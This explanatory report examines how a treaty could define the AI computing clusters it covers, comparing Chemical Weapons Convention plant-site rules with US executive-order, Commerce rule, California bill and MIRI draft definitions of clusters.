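# How an AI treaty could define the computing clusters it covers

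## What a facility definition has to do

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several international agreements to limit or supervise the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found that they largely depend on controlling hardware. They do so because training a leading model takes thousands of AI accelerators (AI chips), which are processors built to do AI arithmetic quickly. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Only a few firms can make these chips, and a large group of them needs a heavy power supply and cooling plant, so they are harder for a government to hide than software.

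An agreement of this kind would require states to report their large AI computing sites to a treaty body, whose inspectors could then visit them. The treaty's facility definition determines which sites a state must report and where one site ends and the next begins. A site or group of computers that meets the definition is a covered facility.

### What declarations are for

A declaration is a state's formal report to the treaty body on the facilities and activities that the agreement covers. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention uses declarations and applies its duties to plant sites. An AI declaration would plausibly give each facility's address and operator, and the number, type and purpose of its chips. Inspectors could compare that list with what they find at each site.

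*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must check that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, by confirming that each model was made the way its operator claims. They must also rule out undeclared uses, by establishing that operators have accounted for all the work done in known data centers and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

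Inspectors need a facility definition both to account for the computing at a site and to identify hidden sites. To account for a month of computing at one site, an inspector needs a complete list of its chips, because a training run on unlisted chips would not show up as a gap in the accounts. She can call a site "hidden" only if the agreement required the state to declare it.

A duty to declare also makes an undeclared site a breach in itself, so the other parties can object without proving what ran there. Similarly, Baker and colleagues write that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspections as a sign of a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it in the agreement as a procedural violation.

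Outsiders could not easily list the facilities themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under supervision through the declarations that states make on joining, with intelligence and satellites used to look for the rest. They cite Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. It used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a fuller search would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips are.

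### Too narrow or too broad

A definition can be too narrow because its size threshold is too high, or because it draws the boundary around each site so tightly that one large installation counts as several small ones. Either way, the state has no duty to report the site and can run it openly, and the other parties have no grounds for complaint. A sound definition can also become too narrow over time because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the computing needed for a dangerous capability may fall.

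With a definition that is too broad, the trouble is numbers. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as technically sufficient is demanding. At the start inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic watch the work. Each additional facility adds to the bill. Some arithmetic on the 20.2 million chips gives a sense of scale:

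- There can be at most 202 sites with 100,000 chips or more.
- There can be at most 2,020 sites with 10,000 chips or more.
- There can be at most 20,200 sites with 1,000 chips or more.

The true numbers must be much lower, since the biggest sites hold many times the minimum. But the maximum possible number rises tenfold each time the threshold drops tenfold, and a low threshold would cover universities and ordinary businesses whose work is irrelevant to the agreement's purpose. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid burdening smaller activity. They also see a limited scope as a safeguard, because verification can leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

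A definition that is too narrow looks harder to fix than one that is too broad. An agreement can require many sites to be declared and send inspectors to only some of them, but inspectors have no right to visit a site outside the definition. This is a reason to make the declaration requirement broad, though a weaker one if states consider the list of declared sites a military secret.

### From chip to cloud region

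A boundary is hard to draw because AI hardware is nested, with smaller units inside larger ones. The table gives rough present-day sizes for equipment built for AI. Its last column shows peak capacity, the most operations per second that the chips could do in theory. One H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and an "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity from any chips. A chip can do more operations per second at lower precision, meaning with fewer bits per number.

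| Level | What it is | Rough size | Peak 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One accelerator | One H100 | 10^15 |
| Server | A chassis whose chips share very fast links | 8 chips | 8 × 10^15 |
| Rack | A cabinet of servers | 32 H100s, or 72 newer chips in Nvidia's NVL72 | 3 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 |
| Cluster | Computers on one network that can work on one job | Thousands to over 100,000 chips | 10^18 to over 10^20 |
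| Building | One data center | Tens of megawatts to over 100 | 10^19 to over 10^20 |
| Campus | Several buildings on one site or on adjoining sites | Hundreds of megawatts, up to about a gigawatt | 10^20 to 10^21 |
| Cloud region | A cloud provider's named service area | Several groups of data centers, often tens of kilometers apart | Varies too widely for one figure |

The figures in the building and campus rows are based on the conversion that Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 100 megawatts corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Real sites need somewhat more power per H100, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so the figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

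Most rows describe a physical object that an inspector could walk around, but the network defines a cluster. A cluster may fill one corner of a hall that also holds unrelated machines, or run through several buildings. A cloud region is a commercial category. The provider decides what belongs to it and groups the data centers within it into availability zones, each with its own power supply. Physical units such as buildings seldom coincide with functional units such as clusters. An agreement can apply its duties to the physical unit, which is easy to find, or to the functional unit, which is closer to what the parties worry about.

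### Rate and total

People use the word "compute" for both the rate at which a facility performs operations, measured in operations per second, and the total number of operations in a training run. The total is the rate multiplied by the run's duration, just as kilowatt-hours are kilowatts multiplied by hours.

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold for clusters at a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s. Its threshold for models was 10^26 operations used in training.

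10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That assumes full peak, which no real job reaches. At 40% of peak the same run takes 29 days.

A smaller facility can perform the same 10^26 operations by running for longer. At peak performance, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days, and 1,000 would need a little over three years. With too few chips, the run would take so long that the model would be out of date before it was finished.

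Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can state its threshold as a total amount of computation or as a rate. (They also mention total processing performance, the measure that US export controls use to compare chips across precisions.) The total alone is of little use for declaring facilities. The owner of a newly built data center could truthfully report zero because nobody has run anything on it yet, whereas its rate can be calculated as soon as the chips are installed.

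The risk comes from models, and the total number of operations is a better guide to them than the rate. A threshold stated as a rate therefore relies on an unstated assumption about how long an operator would be willing to run one job. The scope that Baker and colleagues chose makes that assumption explicit by combining a number of chips with a length of time. For example, 5,000 H100s running at peak for 90 days would perform a little under 4 × 10^25 operations.

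### The four tests

Any workable definition has to answer four questions: how much computing there is, which machines can work together, where they are and who runs them. The answers affect one another. For example, a company might have 120,000 H100s on one campus, split evenly between two neighboring buildings joined by a fast fiber link, under an agreement that covers facilities with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.

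All the chips together have a peak capacity of about 1.2 × 10^20, which is over the threshold, but each building alone has about 6 × 10^19, which is under it. The capacity test therefore gives no result until another rule specifies which chips to add up.

One rule counts chips as one cluster if a sufficiently fast network joins them, directly or through a chain of links. Under this rule, the two buildings form one cluster, and the company must declare it. The drafters then have to choose a minimum speed. If they set it too high, the operator can install a slightly slower link and avoid the treaty's requirements. If they set it too low, ordinary internet connections would join computers around the world into one facility.

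Another rule is to add up the chips at the same location, but the total depends on how the treaty defines a location. If it means a building, the company has two sites under the threshold and declares nothing, but if it means a campus, the company has one site over the threshold. Inspectors need some version of this test because they have to travel to an address. The test works poorly for the scattered collections of chips that concern Baker and colleagues, which have no single address.

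**Control.** Suppose next that the company rents one of the buildings to an AI developer, which runs it day to day. The agreement must settle whether the owner or the tenant reports it, and whether the two halves still count together. Control can also cross borders. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In such a case the chips are in one state and the companies using them are from another. A treaty that refers only to facilities "in" a country would count the chips under the state where they are located.

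How the drafters combine the tests matters as much as how they word each one. If a facility must pass all four, every added test narrows the definition and gives the operator another way to avoid it. The company in the example could slow the link, build the second building across town or transfer half the chips to a subsidiary. If passing any one of several tests is enough, those maneuvers fail, but the definition covers more facilities, and two states may declare the same machines.

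### The diplomatic position

No treaty in force obliges states to declare AI computing facilities. As of early December 2026, neither the announced results of the US-China talks nor the reported terms of the White House's accord with AI companies define such a facility.

The United States and China agreed only in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to "artificial intelligence"), which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release, ways to keep human judgment in command, and a direct channel for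 alerts about serious incidents. The two governments could do all of this without a list of data centers.

President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen later that month and afterwards announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that neither the content nor the timing was public. Bessent gave the most concrete detail, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how that would work in practice. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

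The White House accord is a domestic, voluntary arrangement between the Trump administration and six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for putting these in place, the last of them 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the commitments apply to a company and its models, the signatories have not needed to say what counts as one computing facility. An executive order of 29 September calls for a definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but not for a definition of the sites where companies build it.

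## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a plant site

States have been declaring chemical facilities to an international body since the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997, so they have had to settle where one facility ends and the next begins. The definitions are in Part I, paragraph 6 of the CWC's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex). The annex binds states as fully as the treaty's articles do, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

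These definitions apply to the civilian chemical industry, which the CWC permits but supervises. Article II defines weapons factories separately, and its definition covers the production equipment and any building that houses it.

### Site, plant and unit

In the civilian rules a "facility" can be any of three things, each inside the next.

- A plant site (a works or factory) is "the local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control". It includes any layers of management in between and the infrastructure that the plants share, such as offices, repair shops, utilities, a central laboratory and warehouses.
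- A plant (a workshop) is "a relatively self-contained area, structure or building" with one or more units in it, plus its own supporting infrastructure, such as a small control laboratory.
- A unit is the combination of equipment, including vessels, that is necessary to produce, process or consume a chemical.

None of the three has a minimum size, and the treaty does not define "operational control" or "relatively self-contained". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that deals with these declarations, gives American companies a working interpretation in its bulletin *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Other countries need not follow it, but it shows how one government applies the terms.

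The Bureau takes "local integration" to mean a single contiguous piece of land. If one plant trucks a chemical to another plant across town, the second plant is not part of the first one's site, even if the same company owns both. A plant site may also cover only part of the land inside a company's fence.

The Bureau considers operational control the most important part of the definition. It tells companies to identify who is responsible for the budget, profits, production planning and decisions. That may be a division of the company and need not be the owner. A plant supervisor is probably too junior to count. A tenant on the complex, or a sister business that only has a contract with the declared plant, falls outside the plant site because it is under different operational control.

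Choosing the wrong level of management changes the number of sites. The Bureau gives the example of a complex with four business groups. A company that declared 20 plant sites there would have trouble defending that number and might face 20 inspections instead of four.

Companies also tend to define the plant too narrowly. When a building holds several reactors and only one handles a listed chemical, they sometimes declare only that reactor and its pipework. The Bureau calls this an error, because the whole building is the plant. New wings need case-by-case judgment. A wing that is fully integrated with the old building is part of the same plant, but one with its own crew and foreman might be separate. In the 2022 revision of its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), still lists confusion over the number of plants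 as one of the most common problems in declarations from general chemical producers.

Under the Bureau's procedure, a company first finds the units that handle the listed chemical. The building or area around those units is the declared plant. The company then moves up its organization chart to the level with operational control. The plant site includes every plant at the same location under that level, whether or not the plant handles anything declarable, along with the shared infrastructure that supports any of them.

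### Where the thresholds attach

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. The quantities are in later parts of its annex. Part VII covers Schedule 2, whose chemicals have some commercial uses. Part VIII covers Schedule 3, whose chemicals industry makes in bulk, and Part IX covers organic chemicals on no schedule.

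| Chemical | A state must declare above | Counted over | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, entries marked with an asterisk | 1 kg a year | One plant | 10 kg, one plant |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kg | One plant | 1 tonne, one plant |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | One plant | 10 tonnes, one plant |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | One plant | 200 tonnes, whole site |
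| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | Whole site | Same as for declaration |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | One plant | 200 tonnes, one plant |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the count covers production, processing and consumption that took place in any of the previous three calendar years or are planned for the next. For other chemicals, it covers only production.

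A single plant can trigger the duty to declare, but the state then declares the plant site, and some of the figures it must give are for the whole site. In an example from the OPCW's handbook, a declared plant processed 5.24 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and a separate pilot plant on the site processed another 139 kg. The state reports the site's total, rounded to 5.38 tonnes, although the pilot plant alone would have been under the declaration threshold.

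In practice, interpretations differ on whether to add up the output of a site's plants before applying a threshold. The annex applies the Schedule 2 threshold to sites with "one or more" plants that exceeded it, which most naturally means that at least one plant must exceed it alone. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) instead apply it to the site total. In their example, three plants produce 50, 30 and 45 kg of a chemical with a 100 kg threshold. No plant reaches 100 kg alone, but the company must report all three because they total 125 kg. The OPCW asks states to point out any site that passes the inspection threshold only when they add its plants together, presumably because the forms give quantities by site and it could not otherwise tell.

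An AI agreement would face the same choice with the two neighboring buildings of 60,000 H100s each, which pass a threshold of 10^20 operations per second only when counted together.

The choice of boundary matters much more for computing than for chemicals, because the CWC's thresholds are tiny compared with the output of a large chemical works. The declaration threshold for Schedule 3 production is 30 tonnes a year, and the highest band that states report starts at 100,000 tonnes. An operator in that band would have to spread its output over more than 3,300 plants to avoid a declaration, whereas the owner of the 120,000 H100s could avoid one by splitting them between two buildings. How a large chemical company draws the boundary mostly affects who fills in the forms and how many inspections follow. If an AI agreement borrowed the CWC's wording but set its threshold near the size of the largest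 sites, the boundary would often determine whether anyone had to declare.

The gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds, a factor of ten for Schedule 2, is also worth copying. An AI agreement could require declarations at 10,000 chips but inspections only at 100,000, which would cut the maximum possible number of sites to inspect tenfold. Under Parts VIII and IX together, the CWC also caps the inspections a state receives each year at three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 such sites receives at most eight.

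In addition to declaring plant sites, each state reports national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, including imports and exports by trading partner. In Britain, companies below the Schedule 2 site threshold still give the government basic figures for this purpose, so national totals can include quantities too scattered to make any one site declarable. The OPCW also compares one state's reported exports with its trading partner's reported imports. The OPCW's handbook describes mismatches as a major and long-standing issue, but similar records for AI chips would give inspectors something to compare with the list of declared sites.

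### Capacity by test run or by calculation

The thresholds in the table are all amounts made or handled in a year. They are separate from production capacity, which Article II of the Convention defines as the annual potential for making a specific chemical, based on the process in use or, if the plant is not yet operating, the planned process.

The treaty sets a plant's production capacity equal to its nameplate capacity, which is the output shown in one or more test runs under conditions optimized for maximum quantity. If no nameplate capacity is available, the state uses design capacity, which is the corresponding theoretical calculation. The form has a box to tick for each method. For a plant that can make several products, the OPCW tells states to assume that it makes only the chemical in question for a full year. The British guidance also allows no deduction for downtime.

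In the CWC, "nameplate" capacity means a demonstrated result, although engineers often use the word for the rating printed on a machine. The usual figure for an AI chip is its theoretical peak, which corresponds to the CWC's design capacity. A benchmark run on the assembled cluster would correspond to nameplate capacity.

It is doubtful that an AI agreement should follow the CWC in preferring test results to calculated capacity. A test run is good evidence of a chemical process's yield, which depends on details that a calculation may miss. A cluster's test result, however, depends on software that the operator controls and can later improve, and an operator near the threshold has a reason to test badly. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips can calculate the cluster's peak performance. The CWC's requirement that conditions be optimized for maximum quantity gives some protection against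 a test run at less than full effort, but only if inspectors can tell what the optimum is.

The annual basis is more useful, because it turns a rate into a total without anyone having to guess how long a job will last. For 10,000 H100s:

9.9 × 10^18 operations per second × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Running at its theoretical peak for a year, such a cluster could perform three times the 10^26 operations that the 2023 US executive order set as its threshold for models. About 3,200 H100s could perform 10^26 in the same time. An agreement that defined capacity as the CWC does would need to set a fixed period, such as a year, as the longest run of concern.

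Whether a Schedule 2 plant must be declared depends on its past and planned activity, not its capacity. An idle plant with a large capacity need not be declared unless it was active in the last three years or its owner plans to use it (states must report planned activities in advance). The same rule would leave a serious gap in a treaty on computing, because an operator can start a large job on idle chips within hours. The convention does use capacity for other purposes. Inspectors consider it when they judge how much risk a declared site poses, and the definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes facilities able to make less than 1 tonne.

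### What a site declaration contains

One of the three layers of information in a Schedule 2 declaration covers the site. The state gives the site's name, the owner or company operating it, the address and the number of Schedule 3 plants there. The OPCW's form also has space for latitude and longitude, which helps when a site has no street address. The handbook requires the site's own address, not that of head office, and recommends giving each site a permanent code that it keeps when it changes owner.

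For each declared plant, the state gives the name, operator, building number, main activities and production capacity for each declared chemical. It also says whether the plant is dedicated to the declared activity or multipurpose. If the plant and the site have different operators, the OPCW expects the state to explain why the plant is not part of a separate plant site.

In the last layer, a state declares the amounts of each chemical produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and the purposes. The initial declaration covers the previous three years. Requirements are lighter for less sensitive chemicals. For a plant site that produces unscheduled organic chemicals, a state gives only the site's name, operator, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a broad production range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

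Much of this carries over to computing with little change. Chip types and numbers would replace chemicals, and the distinction between dedicated and multipurpose plants would become one between halls used only for training and halls that also serve customers.

Other governments receive less information than the OPCW does. On request, its staff send them the list of Schedule 2 sites with names, operators, addresses, main activities and the chemicals involved. The list does not include capacities, quantities or the exact building. Similar limits on sharing in an AI treaty might help with states that regard their data centers as military secrets, but not with a state that objects to giving the address.

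### How far inspectors can go

The external boundary of a declared facility is its "declared perimeter". Boundaries inside that perimeter determine how freely inspectors can move during a routine inspection. At a Schedule 2 site, the inspection concentrates on the declared plants, and the Bureau tells companies to expect "unimpeded" access to all of a declared plant, including units that never handle the listed chemical. Inspectors can have access elsewhere on the site only to clear up a specific ambiguity. That access follows the site's own agreement with the OPCW or, if there is none, rules that let the host manage what inspectors see. At Schedule 3 sites, inspectors and the host must agree on any access beyond the declared plants.

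Whether infrastructure belongs to a plant or is shared across the site affects how much access inspectors get. The Bureau describes a company that lists Building 39, its control room, a warehouse and a research center as one plant. The warehouse and research center are probably shared infrastructure, so by including them the company has unnecessarily opened them to unimpeded access. But if a company defines the plant too narrowly, it has more trouble showing inspectors that its activities match its declaration.

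The Convention also limits how long inspections can last. A Schedule 2 inspection can last up to 96 hours and requires at least 48 hours' notice. A Schedule 3 inspection can last up to 24 hours and requires at least 120 hours' notice. Either can run longer by agreement.

The treaty also lets a state request a "challenge inspection" of any facility or location on another party's territory, declared or not. The requesting state proposes a perimeter, the inspected state may offer an alternative, and the inspectors negotiate the final one. An AI agreement with only routine inspections would give states no comparable way to inspect a site that its definition missed.

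### Campus, building and cluster

A data center campus closely resembles a plant site. Its buildings stand on one piece of land, usually share a power connection and security, and often have the same operator. On the Bureau's reading, the two neighboring buildings with 60,000 H100s each would form one plant site, and no one would have to measure the link between them.

The plant site definition fits computing clusters less well when a company splits a cluster between two buildings and rents one out. A plant site must be in one place *and* under one operational control, so the tenant's building would no longer count as part of the site, and each half would fall below the threshold. (Who operates a shared data center is itself open to dispute.) Building the second half across town would have the same effect. In the chemical industry, both halves would normally still be large enough to declare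 separately, so the treaty loses little. Under a high AI threshold, neither half would have to be declared.

A data center building, or a hall with its own power and cooling, fits the definition of a plant about as well as a chemical workshop does. The Bureau's rule against shrinking the plant to one production line would be valuable here, because an operator who trained a model on a third of a hall would have to declare the entire hall. Inspectors could then count every chip in it without first arguing about which racks were used. Unimpeded access would be harder to agree on, since the other two thirds might hold the machines of customers who have nothing to do with the agreement.

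In the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a plant site contains plants and a plant contains units, so a unit cannot be bigger than its plant. The analogy with computing clusters starts to fail here, because a cluster, the counterpart of a unit, can span several buildings. The OPCW accepts that one plant may consist of several integrated buildings, and drafters of an AI treaty could likewise treat connected halls on one campus as a single plant. They could not do the same for halls in two cities, because the plant would then be bigger than the plant site.

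A cluster resembles a unit in that both are defined by what the equipment does together. If one replaces the vessels with chips, switches and storage, and the chemical with a model, the CWC's wording still makes sense. But pipes join the equipment in a chemical unit, and the annex lists feed lines, flow meters and the lines to storage among the things that inspectors may examine. Combining two production lines requires more pipe, which inspectors can see. The operator of a 50,000-chip network can divide it into five clusters, or merge them again, by changing settings in switches and scheduling software, without moving any equipment. An inspector's correct count of clusters may therefore be out of date the next day.

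Distance is also weaker evidence that two computing sites are separate. Moving chemicals between two plants in drums on a truck, as the Bureau describes, is a reasonable sign that the plants are separate operations. But light in an optical fiber covers 100 km in about half a millisecond, and two campuses that far apart can exchange data throughout a single training run if the link has enough capacity. A rule based on contiguous ground would treat them as two unrelated sites.

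Inspectors also cannot easily reconstruct a cluster afterwards. At a chemical plant, they can take samples to look for chemicals that the state did not declare. Chips keep no comparable trace of past jobs, so inspectors would depend on logs and other records.

The CWC attaches no threshold to the unit, and companies that declare a unit as if it were the plant are making a mistake. An AI agreement could similarly have states declare the campus or building, and require each declaration to describe the clusters inside and every fast link that leaves the site. Inspectors would then know where to go without first having to find the edges of a cluster. This would not cover two distant campuses that train one model together while each stays below the threshold. The CWC's definitions don't add up separate plant sites except in national totals, so drafters would need their own rule for that case.

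## The cluster definitions drafted so far

The CWC attaches its duties to a site. The AI rules drafted so far start from the cluster, and only some add a test of location. Three are American (a 2023 executive order, a 2024 proposed rule and a Californian bill), and none of these is in force. The fourth is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI much smarter than people.

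### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power to the federal government.

The Secretary of Commerce was to define the clusters in question and update the definition regularly. Until then an interim definition applied. It covered any computing cluster with a set of machines that met three tests:

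- They were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

"Transitively connected" means joined by a chain of links. Machines in a large cluster mostly connect through switches rather than directly to each other, so without the word "transitively", an operator could argue that two racks at opposite ends of a hall were not connected.

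The order defines "floating-point operation" and "integer operation", but neither "datacenter" nor "computing cluster". The company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring buildings would therefore have to report them only if "datacenter" means a campus. The order also does not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s figure applies to one cable, all the cables leaving a server, or the whole path between two machines.

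The phrase "for training AI" is also ambiguous. It could refer to what the hardware can do or to what the operator intends to do with it. If it refers to intent, a company that built a cluster of 150,000 chips to answer customers' queries would have nothing to report, although it could start a training run on the same chips the next day. A treaty would be safer if it defined clusters by what the hardware can do. The number is loosely drafted too, since the order refers to a capacity "of" 10^20 where it must mean "at least" 10^20.

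The definition covers any cluster that contains a qualifying set of machines, so an operator could not avoid coverage by adding a few slow servers to a fast cluster.

Companies also had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company that split a very large run between two data centers could avoid the cluster clause but would still have to report the model. A biological model could reach its reporting threshold on a cluster far too small for the cluster clause, because 13 H100s running at peak for 90 days would perform 10^23 operations.

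The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Under its interim test, a run counted only if it met the 10^26 total and the cluster met every part of the cluster definition, which made the rule weaker than one based on the total alone. A foreign customer who rented only one of the two buildings, with 60,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days at peak, or seven weeks at 40% of peak. Nobody would have had to report the run, because the building falls short of 10^20 operations per second.

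### Two drafts without the single data center

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in late August 2024. The bill's definition of a computing cluster kept the order's link speed of over 100 Gbit/s and its capacity of 10^20 operations per second, but dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. It also clarified that the capacity had to be "at least" 10^20 and that the cluster had to be one that "can be used" for training AI, whatever its intended use.

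The bill put its duties on whoever operated a cluster. Operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model, assess whether they meant to do so, and be able to shut down their computing. An owner who leased out a cluster and took no part in running it would apparently have had no such duty, whereas under the federal order possessing a cluster was enough to create a duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

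The Commerce Department's version came from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles American companies' chemical declarations. In January 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. A company that owned a big cluster but built no models might never have received one. In September, the Bureau proposed a standing requirement to report every quarter (Federal Register, 2024).

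The proposed rule made four changes to the order's definition:

- The link speed rose from over 100 to over 300 Gbit/s.
- Capacity excluded "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero and so reaches a higher advertised speed.
- A multiply-accumulate, the A × B + C step that makes up most AI arithmetic, counted as two operations.
- The machines no longer had to be co-located.

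The instructions on counting removed an uncertainty in the order's wording. An operator could have put the threshold anywhere from about 50,000 H100s, by using the chip's speed with sparsity, to about 200,000, by counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation. The Bureau said the industry's convention was to count it as two.

The Bureau gave no reason for raising the link speed or for dropping co-location. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) described the new definition as a higher threshold and cited only the link speed. The higher speed narrows the definition, but dropping co-location broadens it, because a cluster must pass every test on the list. Two 60,000-chip buildings on one campus with a 200 Gbit/s link between them could be one cluster under the order but would be two under the rule, both too small to report. If the buildings were in different cities with a 400 Gbit/s link, the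 order would not cover them and the rule probably would. However, the rule kept the phrase "data center networking", and an operator could argue that this does not include a long-distance line between two cities.

Under a definition with no location test, a single cluster can also span two states. Treaty drafters would then have to specify whether each state reports only its own part or the whole cluster.

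The order covered anyone who *possessed* a large cluster, whereas the rule listed acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one. Read strictly, the rule did not require the owner of a cluster that was already running to report it, although elsewhere in the same notice the Bureau described the duty as applying to everyone "with" a cluster above the threshold.

The duty depended more on nationality than on territory. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and to individuals located in the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster in Malaysia, while a foreign company that owned a cluster in Virginia directly, without a US subsidiary, seems not to have been covered. If a treaty made each state declare the facilities on its territory, the United States would have to declare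 the Virginia cluster but not the Malaysian one.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time. The estimate does not show how many clusters of this size existed, because it gives one range for both thresholds, and its lower bound of zero suggests that the Bureau was not sure there were any. The Bureau noted that the threshold for models was higher than the computing used to develop "all or virtually all" models then in use.

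### Public comments and the end of the order

The industry groups that commented in October 2024 said little about what a cluster is. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from CCIA, an association of internet and technology companies, came closest. It pointed out that the rule did not make clear what an owner had to do about a cluster it had already reported and was still running, and proposed that the owner simply confirm that the cluster remained in operation. SIIA (2024), a trade group for software and information companies, also asked the Bureau what such an owner had to do.

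Both groups also wanted a standard way to count computing, and both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Those principles concern the total computing that goes into a model, so they would not have settled how to rate a cluster. Neither group discussed the link speed or the missing location test, possibly because the threshold was so high that few of their members expected the boundary to matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

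In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked for a chip registry to track large aggregations of computing hardware. A government with a list of chips, owners and addresses could add up the chips by building, campus or company, so it would depend less on having chosen the right definition in advance. Someone would still have to decide which chips go on the registry.

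President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized the rule to carry it out. The definition therefore never went through a full reporting cycle, and there is no public record of companies arguing with the government over where one cluster ended.

### MIRI's covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. To make this enforceable, states would have to move every group of AI chips large enough to count as a "covered chip cluster" into facilities they had declared to a technical body.

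A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of the following is true:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

The co-location test covers chips that have no connection to one another, including new ones still in their boxes. The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, so a warehouse of discarded accelerators counts too. The bandwidth test covers chips in separate buildings joined by a fast link. It adds up all the bandwidth, so an operator cannot avoid it by replacing one fast cable with ten slow ones, which the American wording does not clearly rule out. The test of working together has no numerical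 threshold and covers chips that train one model over slow links.

Scher and colleagues give as examples a 72-chip Nvidia rack, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, a group of 32 Google chips, "every supercomputer", and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The three servers hold 24 chips, which is above the limit of 16, whereas two would only reach it. The server example also shows that "co-located" extends at least to a whole building, though the draft does not settle whether it extends to a campus.

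Nearly the same definition appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The website rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, and the report rates it at 989 trillion. Only the report includes an alternative limit based on the chips' memory.

The wording still needs work. Taken literally, "any set of AI chips" above 16 H100-equivalents would include 17 H100s with different owners on different continents, which would make the tests for a networked cluster pointless. The drafters cannot have meant this, because elsewhere they let small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody aggregates or networks them. The definition also lacks the order's word "transitively", so if one group of chips shares a building with a second, and the second works over a slow link with a third, it is unclear whether all three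 are one cluster.

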